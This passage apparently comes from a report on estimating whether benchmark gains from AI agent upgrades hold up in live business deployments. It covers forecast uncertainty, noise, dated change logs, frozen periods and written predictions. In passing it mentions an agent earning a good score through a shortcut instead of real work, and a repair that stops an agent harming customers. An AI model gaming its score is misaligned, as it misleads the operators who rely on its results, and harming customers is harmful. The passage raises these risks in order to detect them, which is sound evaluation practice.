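Suppose that, after allowing for run-level noise, past live gains differed from their forecasts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points instead of 5. A forecast gain of 10% then has much less weight. One run with a 20% loss lowers the estimate to a 4% gain, and ten independent deployments with an average loss of 20% lower it to an 11% loss. If past benchmark gains did not predict live gains at all, the forecast should not affect the estimate.

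The live results can also show that a forecast was too confident. If the standard deviation of 5 points were right, the average of ten deployments would differ from the forecast by 30 points or more only about 3% of the time. An analyst who sees such a gap should check the benchmark link and look for a fault that all ten deployments share.

Estimating the link takes good live data. A company that compares one run before each upgrade with one run after it would struggle to detect a spread of 20 points when run-level noise is 40 points. Li and colleagues could do better because they had randomised experiments with many users. A company with one shop would have to use an estimate from similar deployments and allow for the differences.

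### What operators should record

Companies can make later analysis much easier by keeping a dated log of every change to the scaffold and every model version used, with its exact name, settings, instructions, tools and any help from people. Hua could compare Claude models only because Claude Code normally adds the model's name to the developers' records. In a check of 200 pull requests, that name matched the model in the underlying code changes 96% to 99% of the time.

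At every upgrade, the operator should save the agent's memory, messages, open orders, stock and cash balance. Researchers can then replay decisions from these states with both versions, and charge the old version for stock that later proves unsaleable. Logs of individual actions help reviewers see whether the agent earned a good score by doing the work or by finding a shortcut.

In a frozen period, the operator changes nothing except the model for several weeks before and after the upgrade, so that other changes don't influence the comparison. If a repair cannot wait, such as one that stops the agent from harming customers, the operator should make it, record the date and end the frozen period early.

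Before each upgrade, the operator should write down a prediction with a range, such as "weekly profit in the second and third months will be 0% to 20% higher than under the old version, with 80% confidence". The operator should also specify how they will estimate the old version's profit and which results would count as a failure. If far fewer than eight in ten such ranges contain the eventual result, the forecasts are too confident.

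Li and colleagues set their formula before the experiments but not their analysis plan, so they could still have chosen a favourable way to present the results. Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds in advance, and reported that two of them failed.

Written predictions also help estimate the link between benchmarks and live results, because each upgrade adds one pair of predicted and actual gains. One company will collect these pairs slowly. If ten pairs have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to +0.9. Operators would therefore learn much more by publishing and combining their records, including those of disappointing upgrades.
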